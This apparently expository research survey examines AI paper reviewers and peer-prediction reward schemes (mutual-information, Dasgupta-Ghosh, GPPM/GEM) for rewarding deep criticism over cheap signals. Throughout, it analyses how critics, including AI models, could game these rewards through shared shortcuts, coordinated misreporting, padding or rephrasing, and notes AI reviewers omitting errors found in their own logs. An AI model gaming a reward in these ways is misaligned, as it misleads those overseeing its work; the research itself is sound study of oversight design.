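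The AI reviewers' most common failure was applying a general standard where it didn't fit. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this information internally and does not expect authors to release it. Scientists described a weakness of the AI reviewers in 260 comments. Of these, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms, 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about complaints that something was missing when the paper contained it.

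Users of a public reviewing tool run by Nguyen and colleagues made similar complaints. They voted on only 2.5% of its comments, and most votes were favourable. Of the 283 comments they voted down, about 39% raised a problem that didn't exist and another 17% were trivial.

Whether the criticisms reviewers agree on are more likely to be right matters for an agreement-based reward, and Kim and colleagues' data partly answer this. An AI reviewer's criticisms were correct 84.4% of the time when they matched a human reviewer's and 81.8% when they didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Matching criticisms were more often highly significant (63.5% compared with 57.6%). Agreement between humans and AI models was therefore some indication of importance but very little indication of correctness. A critic rewarded for matching humans would have had no reason to report the 26% of AI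 criticisms that no human reviewer had made, most of which were correct.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that the language model echoed 20.67% of comments made by two human reviewers and 31.67% of those made by three or more. These shared comments may have been the most important or the most obvious, and the percentages don't show which.

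### Can they find errors that take work?

Researchers measure what reviewers miss by inserting known errors into papers and counting how many a reviewer reports. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. His first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything. In the harder final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. Their best system, which used GPT-5.5 to check each paper passage by passage, caught 71.6%.

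Other tests had much lower detection rates. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 ICLR papers, and two older open models found 12.1% of them. In *ProReviewer* (2026), each of 115 papers contained one altered finding, result or conclusion, and the best reviewer mentioned it in 27% of cases.

Newer models explain part of the difference, and the number of comments explains some of it too. GPT-5.5 produced 512 findings on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Nobody checked how many were false alarms, and few authors would want that many comments. A reviewer who has to choose a few points can leave out an error it has noticed. *ProReviewer* reports that some errors appeared in the system's working log but not in its final review. No agreement-based reward was involved, so critics can apparently omit an important finding even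 without that incentive.

When Alharbi added a sentence telling the models to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and the claims about figures with the images, detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models could evidently find some errors that they did not look for when asked only for a review. They still missed 78% of the errors, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

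The errors that models catch don't divide neatly into shallow and deep. One of Alharbi's models did best on invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, which a reader can spot within a sentence. Neither model ever noticed a reversed trend that contradicted the paper's tables. But in Nguyen and colleagues' test, the best system caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design and analysis and only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers. (They checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be clearly valid, with the doubtful ones concentrated among numerical changes and empirical claims.)

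The strongest evidence that AI critics can do time-consuming checks comes from real papers. In Kim and colleagues' study, 28 expert comments praised AI reviewers for inspecting the submitted source code, and several of these inspections uncovered programming bugs or data leakage. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 noticed that the formula in the text and the algorithm could describe different calculations. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The expert admitted to not regularly reading code because it would take too long. For an AI agent with access to the files, such checks may take so little effort that objecting to a missing baseline loses much of its advantage.

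Generic objections can also be the ones that matter. Seven of Litvak's errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, he removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Any reviewer who routinely asks "Did you report all your measures?" would have raised the problem, even though that question fits almost any psychology paper and takes no close reading. A reward that penalised all generic objections would discourage reviewers from asking it.

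### Why do shared mistakes inflate agreement?

Two critics can agree because both are right or because both have made the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions with known answers to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

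Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also resembled each other more, even when they came from different companies. (Part of this may be due to questions with a wrong official answer, on which two good models would agree and both be marked wrong.)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so a high rate of agreement is not surprising in itself. Their measure is

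similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the chance term depends on how accurate the two models are. It equals 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. An organiser who used one AI model to grade another's criticisms would probably meet the same bias.

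Two copies of one model that misread the same code were an extreme case, but partly shared mistakes also raise an agreement-based reward. Suppose two critics are each right about leaks in 80% of papers, with a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes. Both are then wrong about 12% of papers and right about 72%, so their verdicts match on 84%, compared with 68% if their mistakes were independent. The Dasgupta-Ghosh reward rises from 0.18 to 0.34 points, although neither critic is more accurate.

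These studies used questions with a fixed list of answers. A critic can choose among far more possible objections, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to reviews. The high overlap between AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers suggests that something similar happens in reviews, but nobody has measured how often two AI critics invent the same false objection.

### Do different models still complement each other?

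Both planted-error tests seem to contradict the idea that models share their blind spots. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together caught 83.3%, compared with 71.6% for the best. Litvak concluded that models are only partly correlated in what they find. (Running the same model three times did not uncover additional errors, as one would expect of near-identical copies.)

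The six models tested by Nguyen and colleagues each caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, all six would have missed the same error less than 1% of the time, but they did so for 16.7% of the errors. Shared training may not be the whole explanation, since some errors are hard for everyone and a few of the planted ones may not have been real errors. Either way, no reward based on the models' agreement could reveal the errors they all missed.

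Pooling critiques helps only if someone keeps the findings that a single critic reports. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, for 98.4% of its legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, because models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among critics would likewise discard a data leak that only one of them found, although such findings are the reason to use a varied panel.

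### Does this convergence show what the reward would do?

The AI reviewers in these studies converge without being rewarded for agreement, so the convergence must have other causes. Models learn from much of the same text, and researchers often give them the same instructions. Some also learn from each other's output. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) trained models from one family on AI-written reviews and found that their reviews of the same paper became more alike and their ratings more concentrated. Training can also push models towards the typical human review. Su and colleagues' system, for example, earns part of its reward for resembling what expert reviewers wrote. Sometimes several reviewers raise the same objection because it is the paper's main problem.

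AI critics converge even without a reward for agreement, which shows that they have strong shared signals available to them. Some of these signals, such as missing baselines and missing significance tests, take little effort to spot. This does not show that rewarding agreement causes convergence. The overlap studies also do not show that the shared criticisms are mostly the ones that are easy to find. They sorted criticisms by content and not by the effort needed to find them, so two AI reviewers who both opened the code and found the same bug would also count as overlapping.

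These results are more informative about where training would start. Critics that already comment on the same parts of a paper, and sometimes leave out an error they have noticed, could start near or past the tipping point at which the shortcut becomes the better choice. Critics that routinely inspect code could start well before that point.

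## Can a reward pay only for what the cheap signal leaves out?

An organiser who expects critics to rely on a particular low-effort signal can ask for it openly, then reward a deeper report only for the information it adds. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed this in 2018. Their proposal starts from the observation that experts can usually predict what non-experts will say, but non-experts can't predict what experts will say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, and people who know this usually also know that most others will say Florida. Similarly, a critic who has traced a paper's data files can also see that the baseline is missing, but a critic who has only glanced at the results table can't tell whether there is a data leak.

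So each critic answers several questions about the same paper, some shallow and some deep. A critic who has found the leak can then report the baseline too without losing anything, because the baseline comment answers a separate question.

### Conditional mutual information

The reward for the deep answer uses conditional mutual information. To calculate it, sort the papers into piles according to the cheap signal, work out the mutual information between two critics' reports within each pile, and average the results, giving larger piles more weight:

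I(X; Y | Z) = Σ Pr(z) × I(X; Y | Z = z).

If X and Y agree only because both depend on Z, they are independent among items with the same value of Z, so their conditional mutual information given Z is zero.

Kong and Schoenebeck's example has graders who judge an essay's length, writing and quality, in rising order of effort. Each grader receives

reward = a × I(her reports; peer's length report)
+ b × I(her reports; peer's writing report | peer's length report)
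+ c × I(her reports; peer's quality report | peer's length and writing reports),

where the organiser chooses the weights a, b and c.

In the essays from the earlier example, writing and quality match 80% of the time. Half of the essays are long, regardless of quality. Every grader sees the length correctly, judges the writing correctly 90% of the time, and judges quality correctly 70% of the time. Using natural logarithms, Kong and Schoenebeck calculated how much information a grader shares with a peer who has checked everything:

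| Grader checks | Length | Writing, given length | Quality, given both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| All three | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the organiser pays for the total, a grader who never judges the quality gets about 99% of the full reward. In the quality column, the full grader gets 2.8 times as much as the one who judges only the writing.

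The smaller figure, 0.0041, is above zero because graders sometimes misjudge the writing. A second opinion therefore still adds a little information about the writing, and so about the quality. If everyone judged the writing perfectly, the figure would be zero.

In this example, a grader who guesses quality from the writing alone is right 74% of the time, compared with 70% when she judges the quality directly. One careful reading therefore isn't enough to overturn the impression that good writing makes. But if two graders independently mark a well-written essay as bad, it is more likely to be bad than good. Graders earn the conditional reward for evidence that exposes such essays.

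### How large do the weights have to be?

Kong and Schoenebeck suppose ten graders. For two of them, checking the length takes 1 unit of effort, checking the writing as well brings the total to 2, and judging the quality brings it to 5. For the other eight, the totals are 1, 4 and 10.

To make a full check worthwhile for the first two, the organiser has to pay each of them at least 5 units. The cheapest solution puts almost no weight on length and 0.56 on writing, which pays a full grader about 0.13 units. The remaining 4.87 must come from the quality column, so the weight on quality has to be 4.87 / 0.0115, or about 424. (Any weight between about 405 and 435 gives the same minimum cost, if the organiser adjusts the weight on writing to match.)

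With these weights, a grader who judges only the writing earns 1.86 units, less than the 2 units of effort it takes. Only two of the ten graders work, because the other eight would lose by making any effort. The organiser pays 10 units per essay. Doubling the weights would persuade all ten to judge the quality, but it would raise that payment to 100 units.

A single weight on the total would be far less selective. It would have to be about 261 to make the final step worth its 3 extra units of effort. A grader who completed every step would then earn about 243 units, and one who checked only length and writing would earn about 240.

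### The leak and the baseline

The same approach works with the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward, which uses simple subtraction. Kong and Schoenebeck's version for small batches compares a critic's answers with a peer's, but takes both the shared paper and the unrelated papers from a group on which the peer gave the same shallow answers. In the running example, each critic answers "Is the baseline missing?" and "Is there a leak?", and the organiser scores the leak answers separately for papers with and without a reported baseline.

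Take the earlier numbers, with critics who judge leaks correctly 80% of the time and baselines 98% of the time, and faults that go together on 60% of papers. A lazy critic answers both questions from the results table. The expected rewards for the leak question, before effort, are as follows:

| | Peer reads the code | Peer goes by the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Critic reads the code | 0.173 | 0 |
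| Critic goes by the baseline | 0.005 | 0 |

Honest critics still earn almost all of the 0.18 they earned before. Two lazy critics, who used to earn 0.46 each, now earn nothing, because a lazy peer gives the same leak answer for every paper in a pile. If the effort of reading the code is equal to a loss of 0.05 points, reading it remains worthwhile until about 70% of peers take the shortcut, compared with 14% under the original reward.

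The reward also works for papers without a leak. If two critics read the code of a paper that lacks a baseline and both find nothing wrong, their agreement raises their reward, because other papers in the same pile do have leaks.

However, critics can defeat this by lying about the baseline. Suppose they all answer the baseline question by tossing a coin, and answer the leak question with what they saw in the results table. The piles are then random, and the leak question pays 0.46 again. If the organiser puts little weight on the baseline question, critics lose almost nothing by answering it at random, and no critic gains by being the only one to change. This loophole is consistent with Gao and colleagues' impossibility theorems.

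The organiser can close this loophole by getting the shallow answers from another source. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest graders who have only 15 seconds per essay, or a machine-learning system. If a separate system reads the results tables, also with 98% accuracy, critics who rely on the baseline earn only about 0.036 points each, whatever they write under "baseline". Reading the code is then worth 0.05 points of effort until about 59% of peers take the shortcut. This threshold is a little lower than 70% because the critics and the system occasionally misread different tables, but the protection no longer depends on critics reporting the baseline honestly.

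### What does the guarantee require?

Kong and Schoenebeck prove their first result for an idealised organiser who can calculate mutual information exactly. A critic then maximises her reward by honestly reporting everything she has seen, whatever the others do. If the weights are high enough, it is also an equilibrium for each critic to look as deeply as is worth the effort to her and report honestly.

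"High enough" means that at least two critics find it worthwhile to complete the whole sequence of checks, because each needs a peer to be compared with. The sequence may branch. For example, tracing data files and following a proof both require a first look at the paper, but neither requires the other. Each branch then needs two critics who reach its end. If only one critic has looked for a leak, that critic earns nothing for it, however large the weight on leaks.

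Real organisers don't know the probabilities, so Kong and Schoenebeck designed two versions for batches of similar tasks. The version based on matches needs only a few tasks, but the organiser must know the order of the checks. It also assumes that an answer makes the same answer from a peer more likely within every pile, and that a critic's deeper impressions don't help her predict a peer's shallower ones. The essay example breaks the second assumption slightly, because judging the quality raises the information about a peer's writing report from 0.2218 to 0.2259. Even so, a grader in that example still does best to report the writing as she saw it.

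"A few tasks" is also optimistic if the list of cheap signals is long, because a paper earns a reward only when another paper has exactly the same ones. With ten unrelated yes-or-no features, each present in half of the papers, there are 1,024 piles, so a paper in a batch of 100 has only about a 9% chance of sharing its pile with another. An organiser who adds features to prevent shortcuts will soon have too few matching papers to compare.

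In the other version, the organiser learns the order of the checks from the reports. Each critic submits her own answers and can also submit the answers that a shallower critic would have given. The organiser then groups sets of answers that share a lot of information and treats each group as one kind of check. The analysis assumes that there are infinitely many tasks and that two critics who make the same check share more information than two who make different checks.

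The leak example meets this last condition, because two leak verdicts share about 0.10 bits of information, while a leak verdict and a baseline verdict share only about 0.01 bits. The essay example does not meet it, because the probabilities given imply that two graders' quality marks share 0.0129 nats, less than the 0.0185 nats shared by one grader's quality mark and another's writing mark. An organiser who tried to learn the order from these marks could not separate quality from writing. This version therefore fails when careful judgements are noisy and closely related to a cheap signal, which is when the organiser particularly needs it.

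### A cheap signal missing from the list

Conditioning removes only the low-effort signals the organiser has thought of. Suppose the essay form asks about length and quality but not about writing. A grader's honest quality mark then shares 0.0129 units with a peer's. If she enters her impression of the writing instead, the figure is 0.0185, so she would do better to report the writing even if judging quality took no effort. Submitting both impressions would raise her figure to 0.0267, but the form has no box for the second one. Once her peers also enter the writing as quality, the figure rises to 0.2218, about 17 times the figure for honest marks.

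The same thing happens with the leaky papers if critics find a second easy feature. Suppose half of the results tables have no error bars, and the missing error bars are unrelated to both baselines and leaks. Critics who write "leak" whenever error bars are missing, and who read the tables with 98% accuracy, again earn 0.46 points, because sorting the papers by baseline does not remove this pattern.

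Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge the problem, giving the example of critics who agree to report something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. Copies of one AI model wouldn't need to agree on this beforehand, and the feature they all respond to may have no name. It could be a turn of phrase in the abstract that makes the model more likely to flag the paper.

### Large weights and noisy payments

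Applying a weight of 424 to a quantity as small as 0.0115 could also make payments vary widely from one essay to the next. That weight assumes exact mutual information. In the version based on matches, a grader who judges the quality honestly averages about 0.062 points per essay on the quality question, and one who enters her impression of the writing averages about 0.035. The ratio falls to 1.8. For the difference to be worth 3 units of effort, a point has to be worth about 111 units.

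The score on any one essay is 1, 0 or −1, so the grader gains 111 units, gets nothing or loses 111. Her pay averages 6.8 units per essay, with a standard deviation of about 78. She would have to grade roughly 2,700 essays to reduce the standard deviation of her average pay to half of the 3-unit difference. A larger weight wouldn't help, because it increases the difference and the noise by the same factor.

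A developer training an AI critic also has to average out this noise before the model learns that judging the quality earns more reward. The number of papers needed depends mostly on how accurate the deep check is. In the leak example, where critics who read the code are right 80% of the time and the baseline barely predicts leaks, about 65 papers would give the same precision.

### Predicting another reviewer's score

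Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a version for a single paper, in which critics predict each other's answers. Srinivasan and Morgenstern, in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, note that in this version, equilibria in which nobody reports anything informative can pay more than honesty. Their alternative for conferences removes this advantage for equilibria in which nobody makes any effort. Authors bid for review slots with credits they earn by reviewing, and how many they earn depends on the quality of their reviews.

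Three reviewers, A, B and C, score the paper on criteria ordered from least to most effort to judge. One suggested list is presentation, completeness, correctness, contribution and overall quality. After all the scores are in, the reviewers play a prediction game. C predicts A's score for presentation, sees B's, and revises the prediction. C then does the same for completeness, and so on up the list. Each reviewer plays all three roles.

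Reviewers earn part of their reward for accurate predictions, under the log scoring rule. The other part, for reviewer A on each criterion, is

log (probability C gave A's score after seeing B's score) − log (probability C gave it before).

Suppose C thinks there is a 40% chance that A gave the paper 2 out of 5 for correctness. C then learns that B gave it a 2, and raises the chance to 60%. If A did give it a 2, A earns ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If A gave it a 4, and C had lowered the chance of a 4 from 20% to 10%, A loses about 0.69.

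Because the criteria are taken in order, C has already seen B's presentation rating when C predicts A's correctness score, so the prediction is conditioned on that rating. If B merely guessed the correctness from the presentation, B's correctness score gives C no new information, C's prediction doesn't change, and A gets no reward for that criterion.

This design also gives some protection against cheap signals that the organiser didn't list, because C's first prediction uses everything C has noticed. If all three reviewers judge correctness by the authors' fame, and see it identically, C can predict A's score before seeing B's, so A again earns nothing. But the protection weakens quickly when reviewers see the cue slightly differently. Suppose the form has only the leak question. Reviewers who read the code earn an average of 0.049 bits from the second part of the reward, while those who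 go by the baseline, with 98% accuracy, earn 0.061. The gap is much smaller than under plain mutual information, where they would earn 0.10 and 0.76 bits, but the shortcut still earns more. The part of the reward for accurate predictions also favours the shortcut, since colleagues who all use it are easier to predict.

Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium on the criteria that all three reviewers have actually examined. They also show that the organiser can set the weights so that full effort is an equilibrium and earns a higher reward than no effort, but this requires knowing how much each further criterion adds to a reviewer's expected reward. They could not rule out other equilibria, with higher rewards, in which reviewers misreport to raise each other's rewards. The proofs assume that reviewers agree on how likely every combination of scores is, though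 few real reviewers could write down those probabilities. The proposal is theoretical, and they say that only experiments can settle whether it would work.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Predictions can also help an organiser who can't change how reviewers behave. Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, ask each reviewer to accept or reject a paper and to predict how another reviewer will vote. They use the predictions to remove the effect of cheap signals, such as a long proof or a famous author, from the paper's overall score. Unlike Srinivasan and Morgenstern's game, which changes reviewers' incentives by changing what they earn, this method corrects only the overall score.

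In their model, each reviewer of a paper votes on its merits with some probability and otherwise votes according to a bias that is the same for all its reviewers. The corrected score is

(share of "accept" votes − q) / √[ q × (1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀) ],

where p₁ is the average chance of an "accept" vote predicted by reviewers who accepted the paper, and p₀ is the average predicted by those who rejected it. The quantity q = p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁) is the share of "accept" votes that reviewers would have expected before judging the paper. Subtracting q removes the bias. The denominator compensates for careless voting, which makes the two groups' predictions more alike.

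One of Lu and Kong's examples shows how this works. Papers come in three equally common kinds, which careful reviewers would accept 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. A paper of the best kind is hard to read, so half of its reviewers reject it without reading it properly, and its share of "accept" votes falls to 40%. A middling paper with careful reviewers gets 50% and would rank higher on votes alone. But reviewers know that hard papers tend to get rejected. Those who accept the hard paper predict a 31% chance that another reviewer will do the same, and those who reject it predict 23%. This makes q equal to 25%, and the corrected score is

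(0.40 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.08) ≈ 1.22.

With careful reviewers, the same paper would also have scored (0.80 − 0.50) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.24) = 1.22. The middling paper scores 0, so the correction restores the right order.

These figures assume enough reviewers for the shares to be exact. Lu and Kong prove that the chance of ranking two papers wrongly approaches zero as the number of reviewers grows, but their upper bound on that chance falls slowly. If careful reviewers would accept one paper 20 percentage points more often than the other, and 30% of the votes on each are careless, the main term in the bound falls below 5% only with about 150 reviewers per paper. The actual chance of error can be much lower than the bound. In simulations with three or five reviewers, the corrected score ranked papers at least as accurately as the plain share of votes in every case, and its advantage was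 greater when the two papers had opposite biases. But the simulated reviewers made the predictions the theory requires.

That requirement is demanding because reviewers' predictions must account for a bias that they may not notice in their own votes. Lu and Kong describe reviewers who unconsciously favour papers with long proofs. If these reviewers don't realise that others do the same, their predictions won't reflect the bias, and the organiser can't subtract it.

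Lu and Kong also assume that reviewers are honest and make an effort, and they refer to other schemes for rewarding them. At least some of the votes must reflect the paper's merits. If every reviewer judges only by the length of the proof, those who accept and those who reject make the same predictions, p₁ equals p₀, and the formula divides by zero.

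## Can the cheap part of a written critique be discounted?

The schemes described so far reward verdicts, grades or answers to set questions, but a critic who finds a data leak will normally explain it in prose. To apply Miller and colleagues' log scoring rule to prose, an organiser would need to know how likely every possible review is, given any other review of the same paper. Nobody could list all those probabilities, but a language model offers a rough substitute because it can estimate the probability of any text given the text before it. In 2024, Lu and colleagues used this ability to design two peer-prediction mechanisms for written reports.

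### Predicting one review from another

The first mechanism, GPPM (for "generative peer prediction mechanism"), pays critic A according to how well A's review predicts critic B's:

reward to critic A = log Pr(B's review | A's review).

The second, GSPPM, also gives the language model a synopsis of the paper, in practice its abstract:

reward to critic A = log Pr(B's review | A's review, abstract).

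If A's review merely repeats the abstract, it adds nothing to the prediction and earns about as much as a blank review. This is Kong and Schoenebeck's idea of conditioning on easily obtained information, but here that information comes from the paper itself, so critics can't defeat the method by lying about what they saw at a glance.

Before scoring, GPT-4 rewrites both reviews as lists of one-line judgements, each beginning with a phrase such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes". This is meant to remove writing style and summaries of the paper, which two reviews can share whatever their quality. A second model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, then receives A's list and an instruction to act as the paper's second reviewer. The organiser forces it to output B's list and records the probability it gave each token (a word or part of a word). A's score is the sum of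 the logarithms of these probabilities.

Suppose one line of B's list criticises a missing baseline, and three of its tokens express this criticism. If A hadn't mentioned the baseline, those tokens might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their joint probability would be 0.02, which contributes ln(0.02) ≈ −3.9 to the score. If A made the same criticism, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, which contribute ln(0.24) ≈ −1.4. A therefore gains about 2.5 by mentioning the missing baseline.

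Now suppose that B also praises the paper's theoretical analysis. Without the abstract, the same praise from A might raise the probability of B's line from 10% to 40%, a gain of 1.4. If the abstract mentions a new theorem, that probability might already be 35%, and A's praise might raise it only to 42%, a gain of 0.2. But A's gain for pointing out a missing baseline would hardly change, because few abstracts mention such omissions.

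For models that don't reveal token probabilities, Lu and colleagues offer a cruder version. GPT-4 rates how strongly A's list supports or contradicts each line of B's, from −3 to 3, and A's score is the sum of the ratings. They print an example with two reviews of a paper on neural networks, in which only one reviewer doubts a specific step in a proof. The total is 14 points, and half of them come from overlapping remarks about the paper's plots and figures. GPT-4's explanations for its ratings don't mention the doubt about the proof. One example can't show what happens on average, but it shows how a detailed objection can go unrewarded while comments on presentation score well.

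The rewriting step could make this worse, because it instructs GPT-4 to leave out specific details of the paper, including its methods and findings. If a reviewer traces test examples through a script into the training set, the rewritten criticism might be "The reviewer criticizes the data processing", which a hasty critic could have written without opening the script. GPT-4 doesn't always comply. In the printed example, it kept the lemma number. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting must balance keeping details against extracting the essentials, and that the balance depends on the task.

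### How good do the predictions have to be?

Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest work is approximately an equilibrium under both mechanisms. Suppose B has read the paper carefully and reports honestly. Under the first mechanism, A's expected advantage from doing the same, compared with skimming, is at least

I(A's careful signal; B's careful signal | what A sees by skimming) − ε,

where ε is a limit on the error in the language model's predictions. The first term is the information that careful reading adds. If ε is larger than that, the guarantee is empty.

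The error could easily be larger, because ε applies to a whole review and errors on individual tokens add up. An average error of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over a 200-token list. In the running example, two verdicts about the leak share only about 0.07 in the same units, although two written accounts of the leak would share more. Lu and colleagues call their assumption about the model's accuracy strong and expect better models to come closer to meeting it.

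Adding the abstract doesn't increase the guaranteed advantage of careful reading over skimming, which is the same under both mechanisms if the abstract determines everything a skimmer sees. Adding it reduces the advantage of skimming over not reading at all and removes some noise from the scores. The proof assumes that B is honest, so it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which both critics write about baselines.

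### Human reviews against GPT-4's

Lu and colleagues tested the mechanisms on 300 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2020, with 911 reviews. They chose that year because AI-written reviews were still rare. For each of 500 comparisons, they drew two human reviews of the same paper and scored the first by how well it predicted the second. They then replaced the first with an AI model's review of the paper and scored that.

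| Replacement | Mechanism | Mean drop in score | t-statistic | Drop ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Without abstract | 10.0 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | Without abstract | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | With abstract | 9.2 | 14.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | With abstract | 5.4 | 8.1 | 0.36 |

The t-statistic is the mean drop divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. The two mechanisms have different scales, so the rise from 2.9 to 5.4 does not mean the abstract nearly doubled the penalty for GPT-4. The last column divides each drop by the spread of the differences, which allows a rough comparison. The differences roughly follow a bell curve, which implies that the human review outscored GPT-4's in about 56% of comparisons without the abstract and about 64% with it.

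Without the abstract, deleting every other sentence of the original human review lowered the mean score by 5.1, more than the 2.9 drop from replacing the human reviewer with GPT-4. Substituting a human review of a different paper, also without the abstract, lowered the score by 20.8.

Rewriting the reviews before scoring them made a large difference. When Lu and colleagues scored the original wording without the abstract, GPT-4's reviews did about as well as human ones. When they added the abstract but didn't rewrite the reviews, the drops were 12.9 for GPT-4 and 13.8 for GPT-3.5, so the score distinguished human reviews from machine ones but hardly differed between the two models. They suspect that the score reflected the style the two models share.

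They also tested the first mechanism on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Replacing a review with one of another restaurant lowered the mean score by 5.0, while deleting every other sentence lowered it by only 0.5 (t = 2.1). Under the same bell-curve assumption, the full review scored higher than its shortened version about 53% of the time. An average over many reviews can still detect such a difference, but the reward for a single review would give almost no information about its quality.

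All of these models are now outdated. The GPT-4 version and Llama 2 both date from 2023, and the AI reviewers in the *Nature*-family study are several generations newer. The experiment is still useful for understanding the score, but its ranking of human and AI reviewers may no longer hold.

### Does a lower score mean less effort?

Lu and colleagues treat GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human reviewers as three levels of effort, and suggest turning the scores into payments that reward the highest level most. But whether an AI wrote a review is a poor measure of effort. The models were given the paper, while some of the human reviewers may have only skimmed it. A person wrote the second review in every comparison, so the score may partly have measured how much a review resembled what people write. A more direct test would compare reviews that the same people wrote in ten minutes and in three hours.

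The reviewers also weren't rewarded for these scores. They had written their reviews years earlier without knowing about the scoring, so they couldn't have adapted to it. The results show that the score ranks some existing reviews sensibly, but not what critics would write if they were trying to raise it. Lu and colleagues say that the effect of more sophisticated or malicious strategies remains unstudied.

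### Trying to raise the score

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) later adapted the two mechanisms to compare AI reviewers and tested some simple manipulations. Their GEM score is the log-probability of B's rewritten review given A's, minus its log-probability without A's, much like Qiu and colleagues' score for answers. GEM-S also conditions both log-probabilities on the abstract.

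The researchers altered human reviews of 300 ICLR papers from 2023 and measured how each score changed, in standard deviations. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to grade the reviews directly.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Replace with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
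| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add fixed, meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The test in the second row comes closest to a cheap signal. A model that had seen only the abstract invented a review of the paper, and the GPT-4o judge preferred it to the real review. Both GEM scores penalised the fake review, GEM-S about three times as strongly. This is good evidence that conditioning works when the organiser knows exactly what the lazy critic looked at, which here was the abstract that GEM-S discounts. A harder test would use reviews by a critic who had also glanced at the results table.

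Resistance to manipulation depends on which model does the rewriting. With a Llama model in place of GPT-4o, both scores rose when another Llama model rephrased the reviews or when the reviews contained meaningless extra sentences. GEM's correlation with an instructor's grades for about 180 student peer reviews fell from 0.43 to 0.27. On the same reviews, GEM-S reached 0.48 and the GPT-4o judge 0.54. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, points out that a score's robustness to manipulation is separate from its agreement with teachers.

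Xu and colleagues used the scores to rank 20 AI models as reviewers, and the results depended on what they conditioned on. Several large models beat the average human reviewer under GEM and under GEM-S with the abstract, which reverses the order Lu and colleagues had relied on when they treated AI reviews as the low-effort ones. Xu and colleagues suspected that the models were repeating strengths and limitations the papers' authors had stated themselves, which human reviewers often leave out. When they added a summary of those statements to the abstract, human reviewers came first. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 25.8 under GEM, 11.5 with the abstract and 5.9 with both the abstract and the summary, so more than three-quarters of its original score had come from information the papers' authors supplied.

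The remaining score didn't necessarily reflect deep criticism. Across models, all versions of the score correlated most strongly with HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning (0.74 to 0.84), and much less with a test of programming (0.36 to 0.48). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that good reviewing depends on reasoning. But tracing a data leak requires reading code, so a score that strongly rewarded such work should probably correlate more with programming ability. The human reference reviews may have contained few such findings.

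*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. It degrades texts in six ways and manipulates them in six ways, using seven datasets from peer review, summarisation and question answering. AI judges again agreed best with human ratings but were easy to manipulate, while scores based on mutual information were much more resistant. A new score that compares texts statement by statement was the most robust, and was more reliable than GEM and GPPM.

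*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) proposes a simpler score, which the 2026 paper also tested. A language model decides whether two responses concern the same source or different ones, and the score is

share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1.

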